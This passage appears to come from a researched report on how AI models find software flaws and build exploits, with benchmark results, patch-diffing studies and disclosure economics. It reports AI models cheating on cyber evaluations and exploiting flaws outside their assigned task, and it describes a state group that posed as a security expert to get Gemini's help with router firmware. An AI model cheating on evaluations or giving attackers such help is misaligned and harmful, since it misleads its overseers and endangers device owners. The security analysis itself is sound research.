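Nearly all of these results depend on source code. DARPA gave the teams in its 2025 final C and Java source code, although its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, used specially written binaries. The 2025 final, the best controlled test of AI systems for finding flaws, therefore provides no evidence about firmware.

Carlini and colleagues tried Mythos Preview on closed-source programs. The model first reconstructed plausible source code from a binary without internal names. Agents then searched both the reconstruction and the original binary for flaws, as they would an open-source project. The researchers told them to check findings against the binary where appropriate. A reconstruction can contain mistakes, so an apparent flaw may exist only in the reconstructed code.

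With this method, Carlini and colleagues found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some would let an attacker shut down servers remotely, and others, in smartphone firmware, gave full control of the phone. The vendors had not fixed any of them as of April 2026, so the researchers withheld the details. They also do not say how many binaries they searched, how many flaws they found or how many reports were false alarms.

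The 94% from open-source software can't fill that gap. AddressSanitizer normally adds its checks when a program is compiled, which requires the source code. Firmware may also need unusual hardware to run, and an agent that can't run a program can only read it. Both problems would probably raise the share of false alarms, but it is unknown by how much.

In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber can analyse binaries, but gives no results.

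Academic papers report error rates for language models on compiled code, but for narrower tasks. *VulDec* classified single functions, and DeepSeek-V3 only had to decide whether two functions matched. In neither test could the model run the program and check its answer, which seems to be what makes agents accurate on source code.

### Agents and graph networks compared

Unlike a similarity search, an agent needs no example of the flaw, so it could find the FFmpeg error before anybody had reported it. But graph networks are much cheaper to run. Gemini took about three seconds to search 420 million functions once it had their embeddings. In the DARPA final, the seven systems together spent $359,000 on about 54 million lines of code, or roughly 0.7 cents a line. At that rate, analyzing a 30-line function would cost about 20 cents, and analyzing 420 million of them would cost about $84 million.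 This estimate is rough because the systems did not study every line equally and compiled code may take more work. CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models has made the same analysis about ten times cheaper. Two such reductions would still leave a cost of about $840,000, and the search would have to be repeated for a different kind of flaw.

Few people would need to spend that much, because many functions in firmware are copies of the same open-source code. An agent can examine the source code of a library such as OpenSSL once. If it finds a flaw, a similarity search can then look for copies of the flawed function in thousands of devices. Using an agent directly on firmware makes the most sense for code that the manufacturer wrote itself, since outsiders have no source for it and no known flaw to search with.

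Agents also explain the flaws they find, whereas a similarity search gives only scores. An agent's report describes the faulty logic and often includes an input that triggers the flaw, so a maintainer can repeat the test. The explanation is less useful when no test supports it. CERT-EU warns that language models can report flaws that don't exist, misjudge severity or propose patches that cause new problems. A well-written false report may also take longer to dismiss than a bare score.

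Like graph networks, agents can't certify that software is safe, because their recall is known only on tests with planted or known flaws. Aardvark found 92% of the flaws in one such test, according to CERT-EU, but nobody knows how many flaws remain in OpenBSD after a thousand runs.

At least one published system combines a graph network with a language model. In it, DeepSeek-V3 judged candidates that the graph network HermesSim had found, but the system does not search for unreported flaws. The DARPA finalists combined language models mostly with fuzzers, and Zhang and colleagues' overview of how the finalists searched for flaws lists no graph neural network. Fuzzers probably suited the finalists better because a fuzzer can show that an input makes the program fail, whereas a graph network would only have given the language model more possible flaws to check.

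## From a flaw or a patch to a working attack

Finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack. An intruder who wants to make money from a flawed security camera also has to confirm that outside input can reach the flaw, build an exploit, deliver it to a vulnerable camera and turn the access into money. The attack fails if any of these stages fails. Making one stage almost effortless may therefore help attackers little while another still takes a lot of work.

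### The cost of each stage

Finding flaws has become much cheaper. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost a few hundred dollars per flaw, and an n-day is free to learn about because somebody has already published it. Once the embeddings exist, a similarity search for copies of the flawed code can take seconds.

The intruder then has to check whether the flaw is reachable, because the function's callers may block any input that would trigger it. A similarity score doesn't measure reachability, but a language-model agent can run the program and try to trigger the flaw. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of three agents could trigger 88 of 100 real flaws in compiled programs.

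Building the exploit has traditionally taken the most expertise. As one indication of an exploit's price, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher with a working exploit for a given flaw in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. According to *ExploitBench* (2026), a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, Google pays this even for flaws already public.

How hard a target is to reach depends on where it is. Anyone can connect to a camera on the open internet, but an intruder has to get into a hospital's network before attacking a camera behind its firewall. Many intruders don't use an exploit to get in. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that 32% of the intrusions that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. Exploits were the most common way in, ahead of deceptive phone calls at 11%, but making them easier to develop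 would not directly affect the other two thirds of intrusions.

Criminals have also become faster at the last stage, though apparently not because of AI. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who may lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. The median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the change to closer cooperation, since the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

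### Automatic exploit generation

Researchers automated parts of exploit building well before language models could program. In 2011, Thanassis Avgerinos, David Brumley and colleagues presented AEG (automatic exploit generation), which analysed 14 open-source programs and built 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported flaws. AEG needed source code, but Mayhem, which members of the same group presented a year later, worked directly on binaries and found 29 exploitable flaws in Linux and Windows programs. Both systems used mathematical reasoning, rather than learning from data, to find inputs that would bring a program into a state that an attacker controls.

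*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods of building exploits often assumed a particular kind of flaw, a fixed form of exploit or a computer with some of its defences switched off.

In August 2016, seven automated systems competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Without human help, each had to find flaws in binaries, exploit them in its rivals' copies and patch its own. A version of Mayhem won. The final showed that machines could carry out the whole cycle of attack and defence. But the organisers had written the small target programs for the contest and ran them on a simplified operating system, so the result was poor evidence of what such a system could do to a browser or a phone.

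### Frontier models building exploits

Wang and colleagues tested language models on 898 known flaws in real software, of which 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and had two hours to write an exploit. To succeed, the model had to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a secret. A second AI system then checked the record of the attempt to see whether the model had used the intended flaw.

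| Model | Exploits, some defences off | Still successful with standard defences on | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 |

GPT-5.5's 898 attempts cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each successful exploit. Only 21 still worked when the researchers turned on the standard defences, which raises the cost to about $1,500 each, not counting the reruns. The defences still help, but they no longer make exploits for flaws of this kind unaffordable.

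The two-hour limit held back the best model, Mythos Preview. With six hours per flaw, it was still adding exploits at a steady rate well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Across all the runs, the models exploited 239 of the 898 flaws. Nobody knows how many of the other 659 are exploitable, so Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898 may understate the share of feasible exploits it could build.

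The models also exploited flaws that were not part of the task. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 cases, 69 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of 210 cases. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. These cases would still be successes for an intruder who only wants access.

Wang and colleagues tested the models with the companies' safety filters off, under programmes for approved researchers. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 built no exploits, and the filters stopped 88% of its attempts before it used any tools. The figures in the table therefore show what the models can do without filters, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. Such filters matter less once a model's weights are public. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about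 as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

*ExploitBench* is a harder test because it leaves all of V8's usual defences on. It has 41 flaws, and the model receives the patch for each one. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 for 18 of them in the main test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report 21 when they include runs in which extra prompts urged the model to use all its allotted turns. No other model gained full control under the same conditions, although one did so for two flaws with its developer's own tools. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but the benchmark's authors checked the results and transcripts.

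Google offers $10,000 per exploit for flaws of this kind. In one case, Mythos Preview built an exploit that almost never failed, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had discussed the plan Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

AISI's tests cover more of an attack than the exploit alone. In one, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had finished it. Ten runs each are too few to show which model is better. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, but GPT-5.5's result came within about a month of the announcement.

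AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend. AISI could not yet determine whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success rate is reliable only if someone has checked how the model got its answers.

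Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, so exploiting one can yield money immediately. Cheng and colleagues had Claude models attack simulated copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. With up to eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview succeeded against all 12 and took about $35 million in simulated funds, compared with about $20 million for the next best model. All 12 were known to be exploitable, so the total can't be used to estimate how much the model would take from contracts chosen at random.

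### What a patch gives away

Anyone who compared OpenSSL before and after the Heartbleed patch could see where the length check had been missing, and therefore how the old version would fail. In an open-source project, the changed lines are public. A closed-source vendor releases only a new binary, but an analyst can still match the functions in the two versions and study those that differ.

Similarity tools make this comparison. A device owner can use it to check that an update contains the fix, as a patch-presence test does, and an intruder can use it to learn what the update fixed.

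In 2008, Brumley, Pongsin Poosankam, Dawn Song and Jiang Zheng showed that a computer could do much of the intruder's work. Their paper, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible*, described a system that produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from the official patches. They warned that when a company releases an update gradually, the first people to receive it could attack those still waiting.

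*CyberBinGym*, which Song also co-wrote, repeats the exercise with language-model agents. Wijayadi and colleagues took 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects and compiled a vulnerable and a fixed version of each program. The agents received the two binaries without internal names, source code or a description of the flaw. The relevant change was rarely obvious, because half of the programs had more than about 2,800 functions and the median fix came with around 1,000 other changed lines of source code, related or not.

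| Agent's model | Flaws triggered | Programs exploited | Average cost per program | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

Triggering a flaw proved far easier than exploiting it. In the main test, which left out several standard protections, each successful GPT-5.6 exploit cost about $140 on average, including failed attempts. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 exploited programs with those protections, GPT-5.6 still triggered 15 of the flaws but built only two exploits. At that rate, an exploit would cost about $1,400, close to the figure for GPT-5.5 in *ExploitGym*. The protections may not explain the whole drop in exploits, because the agents' results varied from run to run. GPT-5.6 exploited about 12% of a set of 20 programs with one attempt and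 25% with three.

To measure how much the patch helps, the researchers separately tested GPT-5.6 on 20 programs, with and without the fixed version. With the fixed version, the agent triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and produced five exploits instead of two, at a slightly lower average cost. Three extra exploits are too few for a precise estimate. But the researchers also read the records of all 26 successful exploits in the main test, and in 17 of them, comparing the two versions led directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. In another seven, the comparison influenced the search less directly. For example, an agent might judge the patched flaw useless for an attack and look for a better one in the old version.

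Written descriptions of the flaws helped less. On 50 programs, GPT-5.6 produced 12 exploits without a description and 10 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If this result holds more widely, a vendor who publishes a patch will not slow an attacker with a capable agent very much by keeping the advisory vague.

The agents used ordinary tools for comparing and decompiling binaries. A graph neural network would add little here, because a manufacturer usually builds the patched and unpatched versions with the same compiler for the same processor, and most unchanged functions are easy to match. It is more useful afterwards, for finding the same flaw in products whose manufacturers have not issued a fix.

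### Time from disclosure to exploitation

If attackers can turn patches into exploits more quickly, owners have less time to install the patches. Google's figure for the average time to exploit in 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, Kutscher estimates minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

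The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most patches come before the attacks. If attackers exploit four flaws five days after each is patched and a fifth 60 days before its patch, the average is minus eight days. A few zero-days exploited early can therefore change the average substantially even if attackers study patches no faster or slower than before.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, uses the median, which a few extreme cases cannot distort in this way. Among the flaws that his company, VulnCheck, listed as exploited, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, almost the same as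 in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a sharper rise among serious flaws. It confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed flaws with high or critical severity scores in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, is the most detailed recent analysis. It reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. Many of them came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report for The Record. The table shows the analysis's monthly averages for exploited flaws, as reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). The n-day figures are the difference between the other two rows.

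| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in these eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025. N-days account for about 60% of the increase in the monthly average. Much of the rise in zero-days came in August, when there were 22. Without that month, the monthly average for zero-days would have been a little over nine. Google's researchers attributed the increase to attackers turning serious known flaws into attacks more quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days."

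Google's numbers are much smaller than VulnCheck's, which include 495 exploited flaws for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's list draws on many sources, and a third of its entries concern content management systems, mainly WordPress plug-ins. Google's count of n-days started so low that a few dozen more cases nearly tripled the monthly average.

Flaws in routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network made up 14% of those exploited in 2026. Google rated more than 65% of these edge flaws as high or critical risk. It also tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI software, about half of them in tools for coordinating agents. It had confirmed exploitation of only a handful of these and had seen no zero-day attacks on AI software.

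### How much of the change is due to AI

Google's average began falling years before language models could build exploits. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard even the breaches of 2025, when the average was already negative, as the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. AI can therefore explain at most a small part of the fall from 63 days to minus seven.

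It is a more likely explanation for the rise in n-day attacks during 2026, because models became much better at building exploits that spring. Google states in its summary that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but the researchers are more cautious about the mechanism. According to Greig, they write that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. The monthly counts fit this explanation, but they would also fit more serious flaws becoming public while attackers worked as before.

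VulnCheck's figures are evidence against a broad acceleration. If many attackers were using AI to exploit patches within days, the number of flaws exploited in the first month should have grown, but as of June it had not. However, VulnCheck includes many minor products, so its total could hide a change among the more serious flaws that Google tracks. The fall in the median is also hard to interpret, because attackers will tend to use more recent flaws when more of the available flaws are recent. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% in half a year, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%.

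Much of the other evidence concerns flaws that AI found rather than attackers' use of AI. In Google's data, 50% of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Mascellino reports that Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing their agents at important systems. Google rated 58% of the probable AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium.

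Attackers quickly exploited one of the flaws that AI found. Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, discovered it in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups had joined within a week. Some stole data or installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Google's account gives no evidence that the attackers used AI to exploit the flaw.

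Security companies disagree on whether attackers exploit AI-found flaws unusually often. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061 AI-found flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* reports four out of 185 (2.2%), compared with 0.5% of all 2026 CVEs. At the general rate, about one of the 185 would have been exploited. The difference is probably more than chance, but researchers tend to search widely used software, which attackers also prefer. Google regards confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

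AI may have helped attackers exploit more n-days in 2026, but no public dataset separates its effect from the effect of the larger number of known flaws. The attackers' own tools and records would be better evidence, but investigators have recovered them in only a few cases.

### Documented use by criminals and states

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a group of criminals planned to use it in a large campaign against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's developers to disclose the flaw, and believes it may have prevented the campaign.

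Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The exploit contained many textbook-style explanations, which criminals have little reason to write, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for help with the programming. The type of flaw offers some support for Google's view, because it came from the developers' mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and Google argues that language models notice such errors better than fuzzers, which mostly look for crashes.

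The state-linked cases are closer to the search for flaws in firmware. A group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini that it was a security expert and asked for help finding flaws in TP-Link router firmware. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known CVEs and test exploits for them. Google believes this gave the group more working exploits than it could have managed without AI. Google also analysed a group it suspects of links to China, which used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

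Google's account shows that these groups tried to use AI in their research, but Google does not report that UNC2814's requests led to a new flaw or a break-in. In November 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. Google sells a defence against such attacks, so this description should be treated with some caution.

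All of these flaw-finding cases involve language models, and none of the public accounts mentions graph neural networks. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use them. Google can see requests to Gemini because they pass through its servers, and the style of an exploit can show that a language model wrote it. But a graph network can run on an attacker's own computer, and the attacker doesn't need to bring its output, a ranked list of functions, into a victim's network. Investigators who later found the exploit probably couldn't tell whether a similarity search, a version number or a published list had led the attacker to the device.

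## Whether fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers

Publishing a fix protects the owners who install it, but it also helps attackers work out the flaw and use it against those who don't. A defensive search can still be worthwhile if attackers would have found the same flaws anyway, or if the fixes leave noticeably fewer flaws for them to find. Researchers have tried to measure both effects since 2004, and their results conflict.

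### Rescorla's inequality

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper from 2004 that appeared in a journal in 2005, asks what happens if the first person to discover a flaw keeps quiet. If that person reports it instead, the vendor issues a fix and attackers go after the machines that don't have it yet. Call the cost of those attacks $C_{\text{pub}}$. If the discoverer says nothing, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw and it does no harm. But an attacker may find it and use it secretly for a while, at a cost of $C_{\text{priv}}$. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor issues a fix, and the public attacks follow as before. If $p$ is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only when

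$$p\,(C_{\text{priv}} + C_{\text{pub}}) > C_{\text{pub}}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p\,C_{\text{priv}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{pub}} .$$

In the second form, the left side is the average harm from secret attacks that reporting prevents. The right side is the harm that reporting causes when no attacker would have found the flaw. If secret attacks do three times as much damage as public ones, reporting prevents more harm than it causes once $p$ is above one in four.

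The inequality counts every rediscovery as an attacker's, which favours reporting. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, points out that another well-meaning researcher may report the flaw before attackers exploit it. In that case, the first report only makes the fix come sooner.

Rescorla also considered the case where attackers eventually find everything, so that $p$ is 1. Even then, reporting may not be the better choice, because it can bring harm forward, and most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. With a discount of 3% a year, and his most favourable estimate of how quickly people find flaws, he calculated that reporting would be worthwhile only if secret attacks added more than 12% to the total harm. With a discount of 12% a year, that threshold rose to about 52%. He doubted that secret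 attacks add even 10%, because defenders should notice any heavily used attack, on one estimate within about a month.

This is a weak step in the argument. RAND, a US research organisation, later studied a private group's collection of exploits and estimated that they stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The records don't show how often anyone used the exploits, but they suggest that an attacker who chooses a few victims carefully could keep a flaw secret for much longer than a month.

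### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla assumed that people find flaws more or less at random, so two searchers would seldom find the same one. When he defended the paper on a mailing list, a critic replied that long experience had taught him the opposite. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Two companies later found the Heartbleed flaw independently, within two weeks of each other.

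Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for flaws that more than one person had found independently in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins credited outside finders for 182 flaws. Where a bulletin named several finders, Ozment checked their public reports or wrote to them to find out whether they had worked separately. Fourteen of the flaws (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. For one of these, two of the reports reached Microsoft nine days apart. For another, the second report came more than two years after the first.

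The true rate of rediscovery was probably higher. Ozment could count only rediscoveries made while a patch was in preparation, because once Microsoft had published a flaw, nobody could show that they would have found it alone. Microsoft may also have left some second reporters uncredited, and an attacker who had found the flaw would not have reported it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, compared flaws kept secret with flaws made public. It used records of 207 exploits from a private research group, which it treats as a stand-in for a government's hackers. For each year from 2002 to 2016, the researchers counted how many of the group's secret flaws other people had found and published, then removed those flaws and added the group's new ones before the next count. In the median year, 5.76% of the group's secret flaws became public.

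That figure of 5.76% a year understates the risk for a newly found flaw because it also covers many older flaws that had already survived. The flaws that became public often did so within their first year, and a quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, a much faster loss than 5.76% a year.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found more overlap in the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock*, also from 2017. According to the news site CyberScoop, they first estimated rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year, rising to almost 20% in the most recent year. They focused on severe flaws, partly because those had better records. They later updated the paper, so these first figures need some caution.

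| Study | What counts as a rediscovery | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | A second independent report to Microsoft | While a patch was in preparation | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A secret flaw becomes public | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | One year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | All 14 years | 40% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Repeated finds in mostly public records | One year | 15–20% |

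The different periods explain some of the spread, as the three RAND figures show. Differences in who is searching probably matter too. People who report flaws publicly tend to examine the same popular products, often with the same tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that developers of secret exploits look for different flaws with different methods. Automatic testing, for example, often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading the code.

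None of these studies measures $p$, the chance that an attacker finds a particular flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, which measured how often secret flaws become public but could not observe how often a foreign intelligence service finds them. RAND's result could overstate the attackers' chances, because a flaw can become public without any attacker having known of it, or understate them, because attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret leave no public record.

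Even if one of the rates were right, the answer would depend on how far ahead one looks. Counting only one year's risk, secret attacks would have to do about 16 times as much harm as public ones to justify reporting a flaw if the rediscovery rate is 5.76% a year, and four times as much if it is 20%. Over five years at constant rates, the chances of rediscovery rise to 26% and 67%, and the required ratios fall to about 3 and 0.5. Many flaws stay in use for longer than five years, so the evidence doesn't support Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore, but it also doesn't establish that reporting is always worthwhile.

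### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

Fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found soon may still be useful if it makes the remaining flaws harder to find. To test this, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a NIST index of known vulnerabilities, and looked at how long people had taken to find them. If fixes were leaving fewer flaws to find, the rate of discovery in any one version of a program should fall as the version ages. He found no clear fall in the rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the software, the rate fell significantly only for those from 1999.

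Putting all the flaws together did produce a downward curve, partly because recent programs had not existed long enough to have old flaws. Even with this bias, half of the flaws would still have been undiscovered after about two and a half years. (Elsewhere in the paper he gives three and a half.)

ICAT was a poor source for this question. Finders often tested only recent versions of a program, so many flaws looked younger than they were, and the dates of discovery could be wrong by months. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD's source code instead. Its developers keep a record of every change, so they could trace each flaw back to the code that introduced it. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers had long made security a priority, so if the stock of flaws was not shrinking there, it was presumably not shrinking elsewhere.

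They counted 140 flaws over seven and a half years, of which 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. But the decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the 87. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 68% of all the older flaws had been found by the end, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

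The drop is better evidence than anything in Rescorla's data, but it could mean either that the flaws were running out or that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of effort to tell which. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined the records of Mozilla, which develops Firefox, and found that the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A low count may therefore mean that developers were busy with something else.

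The downward trend lasted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

In 2026, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found several dozen flaws in OpenBSD. One dates from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, and every search since then had missed it. AI models have also found many flaws in Firefox. Some of these flaws may be in new code, but the results suggest that the earlier decline reflected how many flaws people and fuzzers could still find, which is a much smaller number than the total.

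### The cost of the next flaw

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, explain why one method can seem to have no flaws left to find when many remain. They tested two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding each additional flaw in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, often by about two.

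For example, suppose one random input in a thousand triggers a program's first flaw, one in ten thousand triggers the second, one in a hundred thousand triggers the third, and so on. A fuzzer with ten times as many machines finds the same flaws in a tenth of the time, but in the same period it typically finds only one more.

Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the times from ordinary fuzzing runs, rather than running fuzzers on ever more machines. They assumed that all the machines could share their discoveries instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so finding new flaws would take even more computing power than they estimated.

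They also give an example of what this means for attackers. Suppose Google's fuzzers have stopped finding new flaws after a month on 25,000 machines. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month. An attacker with twice as many machines as Google would find less than one on average.

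This helps a defender who searches first and on a large scale, since an attacker using the same method needs far more machines to find anything new. It also makes a flaw found by fuzzing a poor one to keep secret, because anyone with a similar fuzzer can easily find it. But the attacker can switch methods. Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg error by reading the code after years of fuzzing had missed it, and fuzzing with more machines might not have found it either.

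### What overlap is worth

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, an attacker secretly holds 20 of them, and defenders find and fix 300. If both sides find flaws independently and at random, each of the attacker's flaws has a 30% chance of being among the 300, so the attacker loses

$$20 \times \frac{300}{1000} = 6 .$$

Now suppose that the methods available to both sides can reach only 400 of the flaws. The defenders' 300 fixes cover three quarters of these, and the attacker loses

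$$20 \times \frac{300}{400} = 15 .$$

| | Independent searches | Same 400 flaws in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's flaws fixed | 6 | 15 |
| Attacker's flaws left | 14 | 5 |
| Fixes for flaws the attacker did not hold | 294 | 285 |
| Unfixed flaws in reach | 700 | 100 |

The same defensive work does two and a half times as much damage to the attacker in the second case. It also makes lost flaws harder to replace. If search time depends on how many flaws are left, finding another takes the attacker about 1.4 times as long as before in the first case and four times as long in the second.

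Even in the second case, the attacker will almost certainly keep at least one flaw, because the chance that the defenders' fixes include all 20 is about 0.3%. An attacker who needs only one way in can lose 15 flaws and still use any of the other five, but one who needs a particular kind of flaw may not have a substitute.

Most of the fixes in both cases remove flaws that this attacker did not hold. Each fix still does the harm counted in Rescorla's inequality, because other attackers can learn from it what to look for on machines without the fix. These fixes help later if this attacker or another would have found the flaws. That is more likely in the second case, since all 300 flaws are within this attacker's reach.

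The second case also shows how rediscovery can be common while the total number of flaws barely falls. The two sides keep finding the same 400 flaws, and the other 600 remain in the code until somebody develops a better method.

### When both sides use the same AI

Ozment listed similar tools as an obvious reason for two people to find the same flaw. Attackers and defenders who use the same language model can probably find much the same flaws, which would bring them closer to the second case. There is some anecdotal evidence for this. Two companies independently found the critical PHP flaw announced in October 2026, and many of Anthropic's reports duplicated its own earlier findings. Neither example shows how often an attacker and a defender would find the same flaw.

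Two people using the same model can get different results, because each run is partly random. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in one run out of a thousand, roughly as with the old OpenBSD error. A defender who makes a thousand runs has a 63% chance of finding it, and an attacker who makes a hundred has a chance of about 10%. As both sides run more searches, they find more of the same flaws. At this stage, the side that can run more searches has a large advantage, and that side may be the defender.

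How people use a model also affects what it finds. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described searches of the Linux kernel with GPT models. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), the university's team first found about 300 flaws, compared with a reported 479 for Mythos. The team found about 600 after organising the models' work in a similar way to Mythos, and about 1,000 after also training them on the properties of known flaws. Attackers with such a system could find flaws that defenders using the basic model would miss.

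Better tools for defenders don't automatically help either. In the example above, suppose a stronger model lets defenders reach 800 flaws, including all 400 in the attacker's reach. If they still have time to fix only 300, chosen at random, the attacker loses 7.5 flaws on average instead of 15. They would have to fix 600 to bring the average loss back to 15. They would do better to start with the flaws that weaker tools can also find, although those may not be the most severe.

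Shared tools also make it more dangerous to delay reporting or fixing a flaw. If many people can find the flaw with the same model, a person who finds it has less reason to assume that nobody else knows about it, and the vendor has less time to prepare a fix in private.

### Forecasts for the long run

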